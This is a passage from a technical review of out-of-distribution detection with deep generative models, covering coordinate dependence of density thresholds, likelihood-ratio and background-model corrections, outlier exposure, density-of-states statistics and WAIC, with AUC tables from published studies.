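A fairly small distortion of the input space can change those rankings. Glow's log-likelihood is about 3,300 bits per image higher for house numbers than for CIFAR-10 images. Because each image has 3,072 dimensions, a change of coordinates can cancel this advantage by stretching each dimension only 2.1 times as much around house numbers as around CIFAR-10 images.

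### Must one accept the principle?

The argument from exchanging two points applies to any rule that decides what to flag from P alone, not only to density tests. Suppose such a rule accepts point a and flags point b. If we recode the inputs with a map that exchanges a and b but leaves P unchanged, the rule still accepts a and flags b, because P is the same. But the input that was at a is now at b, so it is flagged, and the input that was at b is now accepted, which violates the principle. In two or more dimensions, then, a rule based on P alone can satisfy the principle only if it gives the same result for all points that can be exchanged this way.

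One response is to give the detector more information. Le Lan and Dinh call for explicit prior knowledge, such as a second density for the anomalies, since a ratio of two densities does not depend on the coordinates. Another response is to reject the principle that the answer should not depend on the representation, on the grounds that the analogy with classification is weak. A classifier's labels define the right answer in any representation, but an anomaly detector has no labels, so the choice of coordinates may be the only way its user has expressed what counts as unusual.

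Choosing coordinates amounts to choosing an out-distribution, because the threshold test is optimal against foreign inputs that are uniform in the coordinates used. If we record x⁴ instead of x, for example, the test becomes optimal against inputs spread evenly over x⁴, which crowd towards x = 1, rather than inputs spread evenly over x. Järve and colleagues suspect that one can always transform the space so that the out-distribution becomes uniform. The Knothe-Rosenblatt map does this for any out-distribution Q with a positive density on a convex region that contains the data, and the density of P in the new coordinates is then p(x)/q(x). But building the map requires knowing Q, and if we knew Q, we could compute that ratio directly.

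So it seems reasonable to reject the principle as a requirement and still take the argument seriously. Anyone who thresholds a density should have a reason for their choice of coordinates, and nobody seems to have a good reason to choose pixel intensities for photographs.

The argument also applies less directly to discrete data. A model such as PixelCNN gives each digital image a probability, and relabelling the images does not change those probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge this, but note that someone still has to decide which inputs count as distinct, by choosing the resolution and number of brightness levels for images, or how to divide words into tokens for text. PixelCNN also shows the inversion on images, so coordinates cannot be the whole explanation.

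### Densities over learned features

A popular alternative is to fit the density not to pixels but to the features that a pre-trained network, the encoder, computes from each image. Unlike a change of coordinates, the encoder discards information. No test on features can separate two images with the same features, and an image outside the support of P may have features typical of P. However, the encoder may also discard the low-level smoothness that misleads pixel models.

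Järve and colleagues used ResNet-18 encoders from OpenOOD, a public benchmark, trained to classify the in-distribution images. They took the 512 numbers in the layer before the output, rescaled each to zero mean and unit variance, and trained a diffusion model on them for 2,000 epochs. They had no pixel model of their own, so the table gives a rough comparison between the AUCs for their model's log-density and those for the pixel-based spline flow of Kamkari and colleagues.

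| Trained on | Foreign images | Pixels, spline flow | ResNet-18 features, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.933 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.521 | 0.865 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.072 | 0.814 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.490 | 0.731 |

The switch from a flow to a diffusion model cannot explain the first row, because Kamkari and colleagues' pixel diffusion model scored only 0.064 on that pair. Ding and colleagues also compared diffusion models on CIFAR-10 pixels and on ResNet-18 features. They found that house numbers had higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images when the model used pixels, but lower likelihoods when it used features.

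Järve and colleagues computed two further scores. The first uses the diffusion model's differential equation to map an input to a noise vector, then takes that vector's log-density without the volume term. This is the density of the same features in noise coordinates. The second measures how well the model predicts added noise at the noisiest step when conditioned on each of the classifier's five most likely classes. An input scores better when one class gives a clearly smaller error than the others. The table gives average AUCs for "near" collections, which resemble the training data, and "far" ones, such as digits and textures. The last column gives the range for six standard detectors that use the same encoder.

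| Trained on | Foreign images | Log-density | Noise coordinates | Noise prediction | Standard detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 0.873 | 0.894 | 0.877 | 0.753–0.906 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 0.917 | 0.925 | 0.904 | 0.785–0.935 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 0.762 | 0.759 | 0.795 | 0.750–0.811 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.768 | 0.787–0.829 |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 0.522 | 0.591 | 0.809 | 0.787–0.837 |
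| ImageNet-200 | far | 0.638 | 0.711 | 0.857 | 0.881–0.939 |

The log-density is competitive on CIFAR-10, somewhat behind the best detectors on CIFAR-100, and poor on ImageNet-200, which has 200 classes of ImageNet photographs. It does not rank first on any of the three. Giving the density model each image's class made almost no difference on the CIFAR datasets and lowered the AUC slightly on ImageNet-200.

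Järve and colleagues suggest that their diffusion model was too small for 200 classes, and their comparison with simpler densities supports this. A normal distribution with independent coordinates, fitted to the same features, reached only 0.692 on the near collections for CIFAR-10, well below the diffusion model. On ImageNet-200 it reached 0.709 on the near collections and 0.772 on the far ones, both better than the diffusion model. The ImageNet-200 features therefore contained usable information that the diffusion model did not capture.

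Ding and colleagues had more success with all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so having many classes does not by itself prevent detection. Using features from a vision transformer trained with labels, their diffusion likelihood averaged an AUC of 0.952 across four out-of-distribution datasets, compared with 0.929 for the best competing method that used no labels at the detection stage. With five other supervised encoders, it averaged between 0.817 and 0.916, and at least one such competing method beat it with each encoder.

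The encoder mattered more than the detector. Among encoders trained without labels, the average AUC was 0.932 with DINOv2, 0.872 with its predecessor DINO, and 0.638 with a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images. With the masked autoencoder, the AUC was 0.414 on iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals, so the inversion can also occur on learned features. Two detectors based on distances and projections also scored below 0.5 in that test, which suggests that the features are the cause rather than the density model. In a medical test, where tissue with tumours was the out-of-distribution class, the AUC was 0.894 with an encoder trained on tissue images and 0.613 with DINO, which was trained on ordinary photographs.

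Different encoders also help detect different out-distributions. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bhuyan, 2026) trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10 features from three encoders and compared the models' likelihoods. The last column covers CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of damage, such as blur and noise.

| Encoder | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Damaged CIFAR-10 |
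|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
| DINOv2 | 0.859 | 0.963 | 0.568 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |

No encoder is best on more than one collection. Bhuyan therefore ranks the likelihood each model gives an image against those of in-distribution images, and flags the image if its lowest rank falls below a threshold. This combination reaches 0.951, 0.942 and 0.963 on the three collections.

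These figures depend on errors in the fitted models as well as on the choice of encoder. The table uses features rescaled to zero mean and unit variance. Since rescaling is linear, a perfect model would rank images identically without it, but the ResNet-50 model trained on unscaled features scored 0.697 instead of 0.770 on CIFAR-100, and 0.926 instead of 0.981 on damaged images. Bhuyan attributes DINOv2's 0.568 to features that barely respond to damage. That can only be part of the reason, because the distance to the nearest training images in the same feature space gives an AUC of 0.867. The features therefore still contain evidence of damage that the fitted log-density does not capture.

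## Does comparing with a second density repair the test?

A change of coordinates multiplies every density at a given input by the same factor, so it leaves the ratio of two densities unchanged. Let b be a second density, and let f be an invertible change of representation with Jacobian determinant J(x). Then

$$\frac{p_Z(f(x))}{b_Z(f(x))}=\frac{p_X(x)/|J(x)|}{b_X(x)/|J(x)|}=\frac{p_X(x)}{b_X(x)} .$$

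When P has density 2x on the interval from 0 to 1, recording x⁴ instead of x reverses the ranking of a plain density test. Dividing P's density by that of a uniform distribution b on the same interval prevents this reversal. In the original coordinates, the ratio is 2x/1. After the change, P has density 1/(2x²) and b has density 1/(4x³), so the ratio is still 2x.

A likelihood-ratio detector computes log p(x) − log b(x), where b is a second density often called the background, and flags x when the result is low. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no test does better against OOD inputs that come from b, so choosing b is an explicit guess about the out-distribution Q. Thresholding p(x) alone involves an implicit guess, because it is equivalent to using a b that is uniform in the chosen coordinates.

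Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem credit ratio methods with a further advantage, that they cancel the entropy of the images. If the model of P is perfect and B is the distribution with density b, the average score of in-distribution inputs exceeds that of inputs from Q by

$$KL(P\,\|\,B)+KL(Q\,\|\,P)-KL(Q\,\|\,B) .$$

The gap contains neither H(P) nor H(Q). It can still be negative if Q is much further from B than P is, so a poor choice of background can again give the foreign inputs the higher average score.

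The pairs of neighbouring pixels used earlier show how this can happen. Under P, neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.9 and each pixel has variance 1. The table gives the average advantage, in bits per pair, of P over two out-distributions, one smoother and one rougher.

| Correlation in Q | Log-density alone | Ratio, background correlation 0.95 | Ratio, background correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
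| 0.99 (smoother) | −0.62 | +0.65 | −0.33 |
| 0.5 (rougher) | +2.73 | −2.89 | +1.45 |

A background smoother than P corrects the inversion for smooth foreign images but creates one for rough images that the plain test would have caught. With a background rougher than P, rough images still score lowest, but smooth images keep half of their scoring advantage.

### Is the ratio a patch?

Papers on ratio methods usually present them as fixes for the failure that Nalisnick's group reported in 2018. Zhang and Wischik object to this description. Deciding whether x came from P or from somewhere else means choosing between two distributions, and both frequentist and Bayesian statistics make that choice with the ratio. If an input has prior probability α of coming from Q, Bayes' rule gives it the posterior probability

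$$\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\dfrac{p(x)}{q(x)}} ,$$

which depends on x only through q(x)/p(x). On their account the ratio is the principled test and the plain density threshold is the special case with a constant q. Since nobody knows q, every practical method replaces it with a proxy, and they sort the published methods by the proxy each one uses.

Their scheme covers detectors that flag an image when a classifier's prediction is uncertain. If H(x) is the entropy of the predicted labels, they define a proxy proportional to p(x) multiplied by e^H(x), so the logarithm of the ratio is H(x) plus a constant. They admit that they do not know what such a distribution would look like. The same construction turns almost any score into a likelihood ratio, as long as the resulting function has a finite integral, so being able to write a method as a ratio is no reason to use it. The case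 for a ratio depends on whether the proxy resembles the inputs that will arrive. Zhang and colleagues reply that a ratio is optimal when it specifies the alternative correctly, but loses power against other alternatives.

### A background model trained on damaged data

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, started from a medical problem. Software that identifies bacteria from DNA will receive sequences from species that were unknown when it was trained, and an estimated 60% to 80% of genomic sequences come from bacteria not yet identified. To test detection, they split bacteria by date of discovery. They trained on ten genera found before 2011, tuned on 60 found between 2011 and 2016, and used 60 found later as the out-distribution. Each input was a fragment of 250 bases.

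A recurrent network that predicts each base from the preceding ones gave an AUC of 0.626. Its log-likelihood depended heavily on the fragment's GC-content, the share of bases that are G or C. This share ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria and is a poor indicator of whether a genus is new.

Their remedy assumes that an input has a background part x_B and a semantic part x_S, generated independently, so that p(x) = p(x_B)p(x_S). If a second model with density b learns the background equally well but not the semantics, then

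$$\log\frac{p(x)}{b(x)}\approx\log\frac{p(x_S)}{b(x_S)} .$$

Removing the background can greatly improve detection even when its contribution to the log-density has the same distribution for known and unknown inputs. Suppose this contribution is normally distributed, with the same mean and a standard deviation of 20 for both known and unknown bacteria. Suppose also that the semantic part is 5 higher on average for known bacteria, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group. The total log-density then has an AUC of 0.57, while the semantic part alone has an AUC of 0.96.

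Ren and colleagues obtain the background model by training the same kind of network on damaged copies of the training data. They pick each position with probability μ and replace its content with a random base or pixel value. They can also add a penalty of strength λ on large network weights. They repeat the method on images with PixelCNN++. The table gives mean AUCs over ten training runs, except in the last column, which gives the best results from rival methods, including ensembles.

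| Trained on | Foreign inputs | Likelihood | Ratio | Classifier against damaged data | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.089 | 0.994 | 0.455 | 0.942 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.095 | 0.930 | 0.508 | 0.946 |
| Older bacteria | Newer bacteria | 0.626 | 0.755 | 0.635 | 0.697 |

On the clothing images, the log-likelihood correlated at 0.85 with the share of black pixels, while maps of the score showed that the likelihood ratio depended mostly on the object. The improvement on bacteria was smaller but more useful, since the ratio outperformed every competing method. It worked better on genera that were genetically further from the known ones.

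An ideal classifier that separates training data from damaged copies recovers the ratio p(x)/b(x) exactly, so it should rank inputs as the two densities do. As the classifier column shows, the actual classifier did no better than guessing on images. It used a different network and was trained on milder damage, so the comparison is not exact. The result still suggests that the method's success on house numbers and digits depends on how the two PixelCNN++ models score images unlike any they were trained on, and not only on the ratio of the true densities.

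The choice of μ and λ also matters more than the headline figures show. Ren and colleagues chose them using a separate set of foreign inputs, which for the clothing model was the NotMNIST letters. In one run, nine combinations gave AUCs between 0.358 and 0.798 against those letters, so even the best did far worse on letters than on digits. For users with no foreign images, they suggest tuning on training images with 2% of the pixels altered. This picked μ = 0.1 and λ = 100, which reached 0.958 against digits but only 0.414 against the NotMNIST letters, which is worse than chance.

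### File size as a second density

In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) obtained a background density without training a second model. They made images of random noise progressively simpler by averaging blocks of pixels to shrink them and then enlarging them again, and the log-likelihood under a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 rose at every step. They then measured complexity by the size of a losslessly compressed file, using PNG, JPEG2000 and FLIF. Across their twelve image collections, the correlation between file size and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, and between −0.75 and −0.78 for models trained on FashionMNIST.

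Those twelve collections include pure noise and single-colour images, and these extremes raise the correlation. File size is a weaker substitute for the likelihood among ordinary photographs. Used alone as a score, it gives an AUC of 0.077 for SVHN, close to the 0.083 from Glow's likelihood, but 0.414 for CelebA, where Glow's likelihood gives 0.621.

Their score subtracts the file size from the negative log-likelihood. If |C(x)| is the number of bits in the compressed file and d the number of dimensions,

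$$S(x)=\frac{-\log_2 p(x)-|C(x)|}{d} ,$$

and a high S marks x as foreign. This is a likelihood ratio because a lossless code assigns probabilities implicitly. By Kraft's inequality, the sum of 2 to the power −|C(x)| over all inputs is at most 1 for any code whose files remain decodable when strung together, so one can treat that quantity as a probability b(x). An image is suspicious if a general-purpose compressor describes it in fewer bits than a model specialised in the training data. House numbers have high likelihoods under Glow, but PNG and FLIF compress them well too.

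The table gives AUCs for models trained on CIFAR-10, with FLIF as the compressor.

| Foreign images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, S | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
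| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The last row shows a flaw in the experiment. Serrà and colleagues compared foreign images with the images the model had been trained on, not with held-out ones. Glow had partly memorised its training set, so S separated even unseen CIFAR-10 images from the training images, with an AUC of 0.618. Some of the 0.736 for CIFAR-100 must also come from this memorisation. PixelCNN++ shows almost no such effect, and its AUC for CIFAR-100 is close to chance.

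The result also depends on the compressor. For a Glow trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, S reaches 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. Serrà and colleagues report that larger models detect better, because doubling the number of steps in each block of Glow raised their result on SVHN from 0.783 to 0.950. They label all these results as PNG, but elsewhere in the paper they give 0.950 as the figure for FLIF and 0.787 as the figure for the large model with PNG. The other collections show the same pattern, so most of the apparent benefit of size probably comes from a change of compressor.

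### A model of photographs in general

Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, used a second Glow as the background and trained it on 80 Million Tiny Images, a large and varied collection of small pictures. They had found that Glows trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny Images rank images almost identically, with rank correlations above 0.96 between any two. In another experiment, they split two images into spatial frequencies and combined the strengths of one image's frequencies with the positions, or phases, of the other's. The mixture looks like the image that supplied the phases, but its likelihood had a correlation above 0.8 with that of the image that supplied the strengths and below 0.05 with that of the image that supplied the phases.

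All these models have learned how photographs behave locally, and subtracting the log-density of a general model of photographs should cancel this shared part. The score is log p(x) − log g(x), where g is the density of the Tiny Images model. To save time, they started training the CIFAR-10 model from the finished Tiny Images model. The table gives AUCs for Glow alone and with three backgrounds, one of which is their own version of the file-size method. LSUN contains photographs of rooms and outdoor scenes.

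| Trained on | Foreign images | No background | PNG file size | Glow on Tiny Images | PixelCNN++ on Tiny Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.088 | 0.754 | 0.939 | 0.166 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.693 | 0.836 | 0.892 | 0.168 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.668 | 0.534 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.492 | 0.441 | 0.528 | 0.542 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

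Schirrmeister and colleagues point out that neither of the two earlier image studies tested cases like the last row, where the plain likelihood already works. In that row, the file-size correction lowers the AUC from 0.983 to 0.744. CIFAR-10 images are rougher than house-number images, and dividing by a density that is higher for smooth images raises the scores of rough ones, much as in the pixel-pair example.

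The last column shows that two learned densities can easily fail to cancel. PixelCNN++ models photographs better than Glow, and its advantage is larger on CIFAR images than on house numbers. When PixelCNN++ is the background for a Glow, this difference enters the ratio and makes CIFAR-10 images look out-of-distribution, so SVHN's AUC falls back to 0.166. Using the same architecture for both densities avoids this on average, although a PixelCNN++ with a Glow background happened to do well, with an AUC of 0.948.

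No background model reliably separates the two CIFAR collections. Both contain photographs of the same general kind, so a density for photographs in general is a poor guide to how they differ. A more specific background can help. In a test on brain scans, the model was trained on one type of MRI image, and three other types served as out-of-distribution data. The plain likelihood had an AUC of 0.533, the ratio to the Tiny Images model had 0.683, and the ratio to a model of all four scan types had 0.783. However, training that last background model required examples of the out-of-distribution scans, which users often don't have.

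### Training on sample outliers

Instead of fitting a second density and dividing by it, one can show examples of foreign inputs to the model of P while it learns. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced this method under the name outlier exposure. For generative models, as Zhang and Wischik describe it, they minimise

$$\max\{0,\;C-\log p_\theta(x_{\text{in}})+\log p_\theta(x_{\text{out}})\} ,$$

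where x_in is a training image, x_out a sample outlier and C the number of pixels. The loss is zero once the training image has the higher log-likelihood by at least C. At test time the detector thresholds the likelihood as usual, so the guess about Q is contained in the outliers and the final score involves only one density.

By design, outlier exposure moves the fitted density away from P's density, p(x), and towards a multiple of p(x)/q(x), which is better at detecting Q.

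With Tiny Images as outliers, from which they removed the CIFAR images, Hendrycks and his co-authors obtained AUCs of 0.758 for SVHN, 0.685 for CIFAR-100 and 0.909 for LSUN, using PixelCNN++. Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced the fixed margin C with a comparison between the model of P and the Tiny Images model. For each outlier x they add the penalty

$$-\lambda\,\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\log g(x)-\log p_\theta(x)}{T}\right),$$

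where σ is the logistic function, λ a weight and T a constant that softens differences in log-likelihood. With T = 1, the value of σ is the probability that x came from the general collection, if both sources are equally likely beforehand. The table compares the two losses on a Glow trained on CIFAR-10.

| Foreign images | Likelihood, no outliers | Likelihood, fixed margin | Likelihood, their loss | Ratio, their loss |
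|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.088 | 0.842 | 0.955 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.723 | 0.849 | 0.845 |
| LSUN | 0.693 | 0.820 | 0.949 | 0.941 |

Dividing by the second density at test time adds little after training with their loss, because the model of P already contains the comparison. The largest improvement over the ratio without outliers, from 0.668 to 0.845, is on CIFAR-100, where every plain ratio did poorly. But when the model is trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, the ratio reaches only 0.598 even with the loss.

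These outliers are a favourable sample because Tiny Images contains very many small photographs like those in the test collections, even when the experimenters leave out the test images themselves. Zhang and Wischik suspect that this is why real auxiliary images work better than altered training images. They call it "an open question" how far a proxy generalises to foreign inputs that it does not resemble.

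An ordinary classifier can also estimate the ratio without any density model. If it is trained to separate equal numbers of in-distribution inputs and proxy outliers, and gives x the probability c(x) of being an outlier, then c(x)/(1 − c(x)) estimates q(x)/p(x). *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) applies this identity to a network's features to decide whether each pixel of an image belongs to an out-of-distribution object. Its outliers come from outlier exposure.

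### The corrections in later work

Researchers have since applied some of the corrections to newer kinds of model. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that complexity strongly affects the low-noise terms of a diffusion model's likelihood bound. Its complexity-corrected ratio performed comparably to the best generative detectors of the time.

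In 2026, *The Signal in the Noise* acknowledged that likelihood corrections, including those based on compressed file size and background models, partly address the failure of CIFAR-10 models to detect SVHN images as out-of-distribution. Its objections to these two corrections are mainly practical. Some kinds of data have no suitable compressor, and a background model requires a second round of training and may require out-of-distribution data. The last objection only partly applies to the method of Ren and colleagues, who train their background model on corrupted in-distribution data but use out-of-distribution data to choose its settings.

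Citing Osada and colleagues, Kim and Yoon (2026) make the more general complaint that existing likelihood-based scores often get worse either when the foreign images have lower entropy than the training data or when they have higher entropy. The file-size results fit this description, since detection improved greatly for a CIFAR-10 model tested on house numbers and worsened greatly for an SVHN model tested on CIFAR-10. The ratio to a matching model of Tiny Images does not fit it, because detection improved in both cases. Its remaining weakness is in separating collections of similar complexity, such as the two CIFARs.

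### What a ratio cannot detect

A likelihood ratio is still one number computed from the input, so the proof by Zhang and colleagues applies to it as it does to the log-density. Whatever the background density, if the ratio does not determine the input, some out-distribution has exactly the same distribution of ratios as P.

Let P be the standard normal distribution in the plane, N(0, I), and let the background be N(0, 4I), which has the same centre and twice the spread. If r is the distance from the origin,

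$$\log\frac{p(x)}{b(x)}=\log 4-\tfrac12 r^2+\tfrac18 r^2=\log 4-\tfrac38 r^2 .$$

The ratio depends only on r and falls as r grows, so it ranks every pair of points exactly as log p does. It gives the best possible test against inputs from the background itself, with an AUC of 0.8 and a power of 47% at a false positive rate of 5%. But the out-distribution folded into two opposite quadrants and the one collapsed onto the diagonal have the same distribution of r as P, and therefore the same distributions of log p and the ratio. At the same false positive rate, the test flags 5% of the inputs from each.

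Now give the background variance 4 in the first coordinate and variance 1 in the second. The terms in x₂ cancel, which leaves

$$\log\frac{p(x)}{b(x)}=\log 2-\tfrac38 x_1^2 .$$

The test no longer depends on x₂. It still fails to detect the folded distribution, because folding changes only the sign of x₂. Its performance on the diagonal is no longer exactly chance, because moving points there changes x₁. It also fails to detect an out-distribution that draws x₁ as P does but always sets x₂ to 10, which the plain density would have detected easily. All samples from this distribution lie far outside the region where P puts its mass, yet their ratios have the same distribution as the ratios of samples from P.

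A third background has variance 1 in both coordinates and a correlation of 0.1 between them. The resulting test mostly measures the product x₁x₂. The table compares AUCs for the three backgrounds.

| Background | Folded into two quadrants | On the diagonal | x₂ always 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance 4 in both coordinates | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Variances 4 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Variance 1, correlation 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.31 |
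| Best possible | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The correlated background detects the folded distribution about as well as any test can, because it puts more density in the top-right and bottom-left quadrants, where foreign points happen to be more common. If the distribution had been folded into the other two quadrants, the same test would have an AUC of about 0.25. Even an AUC above 0.5 does not guarantee a useful detector. With variances 4 and 1, the test has an AUC of 0.58 on the diagonal, but at a false positive rate of 5% it flags only about 2% of those points.

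## Do further statistics repair the test?

A detector can use several statistics from the same model for each input, rather than just one, such as the log-density or a likelihood ratio. Each added statistic can let it detect out-distributions it missed before, but others remain undetectable.

Suppose P is the standard normal distribution in the plane, and a test can use the product x₁x₂ as well as log p. Folding P into the top-right and bottom-left quadrants leaves each point's log p unchanged but makes all the products positive, whereas half are negative under P. A test that flags positive products has an AUC of 0.75, the highest any test can achieve against the folded distribution.

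Now suppose we draw a point from P and flip the signs of both coordinates whenever x₁ is negative. All samples then lie in the right half of the plane. Flipping both signs changes neither the distance from the origin nor the product of the coordinates, so these two statistics have the same joint distribution as under P. No test that uses only these statistics can detect this out-distribution at any batch size. The table gives the best AUC a test can reach with each set of information.

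| Out-distribution | log p | log p and x₁x₂ | The full input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folded into two quadrants | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| On the diagonal | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Right half of the plane | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

If r is the distance from the origin, then

$$(x_1\pm x_2)^2=r^2\pm 2x_1x_2 ,$$

so the two statistics fix the size of the sum and of the difference. At most four points share the same values: (x₁, x₂), (x₂, x₁) and their negatives. Log p alone leaves a whole circle. An out-distribution that matches both statistics can therefore hide at most 2 bits of divergence from P, and no test has an AUC above 0.875 against it. One that matches only log p can hide any amount, because its samples can lie on an arbitrarily short arc of each circle.

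In the plane, recording x₁ as a third statistic would fully determine the input. But for images with 3,072 dimensions, three smooth statistics are usually all constant along surfaces of 3,069 dimensions. Zhang and colleagues' proof for one statistic also applies to a list of statistics, so the test will miss some out-distribution unless the list determines the input.

### Rare values of several statistics

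Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compute several statistics for each training image and flag a new image if its values are rare. The name comes from physics, where the density of states counts how many configurations of a system share a given value of a property such as energy. For Glow they use the log-density, its noise term and its volume term. The log-density is the sum of the other two, so only two of the three are independent. For variational autoencoders they use five statistics, one of which is also redundant because it is the difference of two others.

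The method combines the statistics in two ways. The kernel version estimates a separate one-dimensional density for each statistic and adds the log densities. The other version fits a one-class support vector machine to all the statistics together, drawing a boundary around most of the training data.

Keeping the two terms separate helps when foreign images shift them in opposite directions. Suppose both terms are independent and normally distributed under P with a standard deviation of 1, and foreign images have a noise term 3 lower and a volume term 3 higher. The shifts cancel in the log-density, which then has the same distribution for both kinds of image, so any test on it does no better than chance. Scoring the rarity of each term and adding the two scores gives an AUC of 0.994.

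Morningstar and colleagues found a real case of this with a Glow trained on CelebA. When they plotted the noise term against the volume term, the CIFAR-10 images lay clearly apart from the faces, even though the log-densities of the two sets overlap. Nalisnick's group had treated that overlap as a fundamental limitation of deep generative models. The table gives Morningstar and colleagues' AUCs for Glow, with the single-image typicality test for comparison.

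| Trained on | Foreign images | Likelihood | Typicality | Kernel version | Support vector version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.064 | 0.870 | 0.973 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.914 | 0.848 | 0.976 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 0.794 | 0.754 | 0.914 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.548 | 0.569 | 0.571 |
| CIFAR-10 | upside-down CIFAR-10 | 0.505 | 0.501 | 0.533 | 0.523 |
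| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.404 | 0.634 | 0.861 | 0.949 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.988 | 0.962 |

The method corrects the inversion on house numbers without losing much where the likelihood already worked. It does barely better than chance on CIFAR-100 and on upside-down photographs, even though most people would notice that a photograph is upside down.

The final rule still flags low densities, but of the statistics rather than the inputs. It is therefore the best test against foreign inputs that are uniform in those statistics, but it can fail to use evidence that the statistics contain. In the plane, with log p and x₁x₂ as the statistics, the products are distributed symmetrically around zero under P. A density rule therefore ignores their sign and has an AUC of 0.5 against the folded distribution. Among points at a given distance from the origin, the products concentrate near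 their largest and smallest possible values, and points on the diagonal always have the largest. The exact joint density of the two statistics is infinite there, so a threshold on it has an AUC of 0 against the diagonal, although the best test on the same two statistics has an AUC of 1. Adding separate densities for the two statistics avoids this reversal and does better than chance on the diagonal.

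Morningstar and colleagues derived a bound for choosing between statistics, but its values for several statistics were too close to tell apart, so they kept them all. The bound depends only on P, so it could not have shown which statistic would detect a particular Q. They also tested whether adding useless statistics makes detection worse. For a model trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, adding 10,000 random numbers with the same distribution for both datasets lowered the AUC by about 1%. Adding about 80 deliberately misleading statistics, which always took their most typical value on the MNIST digits, lowered it by as much. They infer that one may not need to choose statistics carefully. But the AUC for this pair started at 0.998, whereas for a pair like the two CIFARs it is already close to chance.

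The results also depend on the model. When *The Signal in the Noise* repeated the kernel version with flow matching, the AUC for CIFAR-10 was 0.802 against SVHN but only 0.432 against CelebA. Image preparation may explain part of the difference on faces. The paper cites a diffusion-based detector by Heng and colleagues whose AUC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA was 0.999 when they enlarged the CIFAR-10 images and 0.502 when they shrank the faces.

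### Disagreement between models

Another idea is to measure how firmly the training data determine an image's likelihood. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) explains the reasoning: many different models fit the training data plausibly, and a single fitted model gives no sign of how much they differ on foreign inputs. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, train several models with different random starting points and compute

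$$\text{WAIC}(x)=\mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]-\mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)] ,$$

where the mean and variance are taken over the models. A low score marks x as foreign. The name stands for the Watanabe-Akaike information criterion, a standard tool for comparing statistical models.

The variance would not have to be very large to correct the inversion. The 2018 Glow gave house numbers an advantage of about 3,300 bits, or 2,290 nats. If the models agreed perfectly on CIFAR-10 images, a standard deviation of 48 nats on house numbers, or 0.02 bits per dimension, would cancel that advantage.

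In practice the score has done poorly. Morningstar and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.143 against SVHN with five Glows trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.064 for the likelihood. *The Signal in the Noise* reports 0.332 with five flow-matching models. The variance term also made detection worse where the likelihood worked. For models trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, it lowered the AUC from 0.990 to 0.802 with Glow and from 0.980 to 0.745 with flow matching.

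The flow-matching models differed in their likelihoods about as much on CIFAR-10 images as on house numbers. *The Signal in the Noise* suggests that flow matching gives more stable likelihoods than Glow, but this cannot fully explain the result, because the five Glow models also failed. Models with the same design may have the same errors. And if the high likelihoods are correct, there is no error to make the models differ. The variance between five perfect models of N(0,1) is zero at every point, so against N(0, 0.1²) their WAIC score has the same AUC as the plain likelihood, 0.06.

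### Likelihood regret

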